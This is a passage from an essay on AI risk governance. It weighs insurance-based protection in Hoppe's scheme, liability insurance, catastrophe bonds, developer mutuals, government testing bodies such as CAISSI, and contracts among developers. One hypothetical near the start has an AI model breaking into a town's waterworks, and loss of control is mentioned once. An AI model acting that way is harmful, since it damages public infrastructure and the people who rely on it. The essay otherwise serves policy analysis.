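Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an anarchist economist, argued in the late 1990s that insurance companies would make the best protection agencies. An insurer that compensates its customers for crimes loses money when a crime succeeds, so it has a reason to prevent crimes and to recover its costs from the criminal. Hoppe expected insurers to refuse cover to people who provoke fights, and to take disputes between customers of different insurers to independent arbitrators.

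If an AI model broke into the waterworks of the town in the earlier example, the town's insurer would, in Hoppe's scheme, pay the town $200 million and then claim the money from the developer or the developer's insurer. Since either insurer might end up paying, both would want to know in advance how dangerous the model was, and the town would gain a well-informed firm on its side, its own insurer.

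Insurers can also help when the victims are scattered. In the earlier example, a $400,000 test prevented $1 million of expected damage, but each of 10,000 protection agencies would have saved only $100. If ten insurers each covered a tenth of the same risk, each would save $100,000, and any five of them could profitably share the cost. A reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) that carried half the risk would save $500,000, so it would pay for the whole test itself.

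Similarly, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged brick houses and better firefighting, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. An insurer that covers a whole street benefits when a brick house protects the houses next door, though the owner of the brick house does not.

Hoppe's insurers mainly protect possible victims, whereas most proposals for AI concern liability insurance, which pays the people that a policyholder harms. LawAI would require developers to buy it, so that insurers stand to lose their own capital if they misjudge the risk. A developer would presumably still choose its insurer, but it would gain little from choosing a gullible one if that insurer then lost money and raised its premiums.

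An insurer stands to lose much more than a certifier. The certifier in an earlier example was worth $100 million, so it had no financial reason to spend more than $1 million to remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. An insurer that had to pay the first $5 billion of the damage would have a financial reason to spend up to $50 million to remove the same risk.

Insurers can be careless too. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, an insurer that charges far too little still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its managers may collect bonuses in all ten. An insurer with only $500 million of capital can't lose more than that, so preventing the disaster is worth only 1% of that amount to it, or $5 million a year.

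Somebody therefore has to check that insurers can pay claims. Governments do this now. Without a state, private certifiers would have to do it, probably including the agencies that rate insurers' finances. Insurers usually pay for those ratings, so the question of who pays the certifier would return, but in an easier form, because outsiders can measure an insurer's capital more readily than a model's dangers.

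### Insurance against the end of the world

Nozick allowed people to impose some risks on strangers if they paid for the harm. In 2023 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, applied a similar principle to AI catastrophe. He argued that a developer whose work might kill everyone imposes a huge risk on people who never agreed to it, and that limited liability lets the company avoid paying for the harm. Even a strict libertarian could therefore demand that the developer carry insurance priced according to how carefully it behaves. Soares argued that even someone who wants very little government should object to letting developers carry on as they do now, though he said he wasn't recommending a particular policy.

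The price of such insurance would depend almost entirely on the estimated chance that a project kills everyone, which nobody can check. Suppose each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, far less than US agencies assume when they write safety rules. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the fair premium would be $8 trillion, which no developer could afford. If it were one in a billion, the premium would be $8 million, which any frontier developer could afford.

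Ordinary insurers learn to estimate risks because they lose money when they guess too low. An insurer that underestimated the risk of extinction would never have to pay a claim, so Soares's insurance can't rely on the insurer's fear of loss. In practice it would ban the project until the developer persuaded somebody that the danger was tiny, and the insurer would be another certifier paid by its client.

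The argument still has force against people who defend uninsured development on grounds of liberty. It shows that property rights alone don't entitle a developer to risk other people's lives, though it doesn't establish who should assess that risk.

### Losses too large to pay

A catastrophe can cost more than an insurer can pay even if it doesn't kill everyone. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion and the CrowdStrike computer failure of 2024 cost tens of billions. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, many limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the US government had to step in. Trout works for AIUC, the insurance start-up behind AIUC-1, but he did the research before joining.

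One way to raise more money is to sell catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put money into a separate company and the developer pays them a regular fee for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happens, they can lose their money. Because the money is set aside from the start, payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But investors may still want a certificate before they buy, and the developer might again hire the certifier.

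Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers would own together. If six equal members had to meet a $12 billion claim, each would pay $2 billion, so each would have a strong reason to inspect the other five. Kosher agencies likewise check each other's work because one agency's mistake embarrasses them all. Nuclear power companies already insure some of their risks through a mutual. But the members of an AI mutual might agree to be lenient with each other, and they would have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what the mutual could pay.

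A government can pay more than any of these. Trout (2024) proposed that it cover disasters itself and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. He accepted that even governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe.

### Poor data and reluctant insurers

Insurers have almost no record of AI disasters. Trout replies that insurers had little data on nuclear power either, yet by the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. The estimate in the latest government report at the time was one in 20,000. He adds that attacking an AI system to test it is much cheaper than stress-testing a reactor.

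This precedent is encouraging, but a reactor changes little over decades, whereas some developers update their models almost weekly. Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. CSIS says that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers control risk as well as price it. Trout is more positive, noting that cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously and require certain security measures.

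He also argues that crude prices are better than none. A premium based on a developer's size would at least rise as the developer did more business, which would discourage reckless growth. But careful and careless developers of the same size would pay the same premium. An insurer that prices this way has no use for a certificate, and the developer has no extra reason to earn one.

The law also limits liability insurers' losses. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a developer is generally liable only if victims can prove that it skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. An insurer may then save more by hiring good lawyers than by making the model safer. Trout says this has happened in cyber insurance, where insurers' lawyers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client to avoid creating evidence of negligence.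 Making developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault would bring the insurer's losses closer to the actual damage.

Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Mosaic, another insurer, attributed its reluctance to the technology's "black box" character. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that three others, Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, offer AI cover through Google Cloud, though such arrangements are still rare. Trout says that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy as much cover as they need.

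If a law required insurance that nobody would sell, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to relent. The government might subsidise the insurance, but that would weaken insurers' reason to be strict. The richest developers could instead create a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent company, which would satisfy a badly written law without any outside check. A compulsory scheme would therefore have to exclude captives and set a minimum level of cover.

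Compulsory insurance looks most promising for losses of up to several billion dollars, such as those from data leaks and break-ins, because insurers could survive those claims and learn from them. For bioweapons or loss of control, the insurer's capital covers too little of the harm for insurance to replace other safeguards.

### Testing by governments

A government that tests models itself has no fee to lose and no shareholders to please, but it has other reasons to be lenient. It may want its own country's developers to beat foreign ones, or it may have promised voters that the industry will thrive.

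The American testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited another outlet's report. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

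The same article, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

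None of this proves that anyone has changed a result, but when a tester publishes nothing, outsiders have no way to find out. CAISSI's staff also have only one employer to please, while an unpopular private certifier can look for other clients.

Government testers may also need the developer's permission. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute in September 2026. A public tester that relies on developers to submit models voluntarily can lose access after a harsh report, much as METR can.

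Competition between governments would help here. If the American and British testers both examined a model and published their results, neither could easily hide a serious flaw that the other had found. The Federation's clearinghouse would instead assign auditors by a public random draw. Politicians could still influence which auditors it accredits, but they would have little say over who audits a particular company.

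### What a contract can do

Developers could adopt many of these remedies without a law. The six signatories of the White House accord could agree to pay into a fund, accept assessors chosen by lot, and give them access to a fixed list of records. Each could deposit $100 million with a bank, which it would forfeit if it turned an assessor away. They would need an arbitrator to settle disputes about the contract. Subscriptions, repeat checks and mutual insurance can also be arranged by contract. Buyers and insurers could encourage developers to join by accepting only certificates issued under these agreements.

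Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it. In an invented example, five careful developers each have a 0.5% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a sixth has a 5% chance. If only the five sign, and each halves its risk, the expected number of accidents falls by just a sixth, because most of the risk comes from the sixth developer.

Under polycentric law, the protection agencies or insurers of possible victims could sue that company or keep its model away from their customers. If the model spreads over the internet, they would have to act together, and an alliance strong enough to shut out a dangerous developer could also shut out a harmless, low-priced one, as Cowen warned. Where no such agencies exist, only a government can make the sixth developer accept an assigned assessor, hand over its records or buy insurance.

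Even a government may not get every firm to submit an audit. Gujarat could close a factory for not submitting one, yet about three in ten of the factories in the experiment submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or said the rule didn't cover them, and others took the risk.
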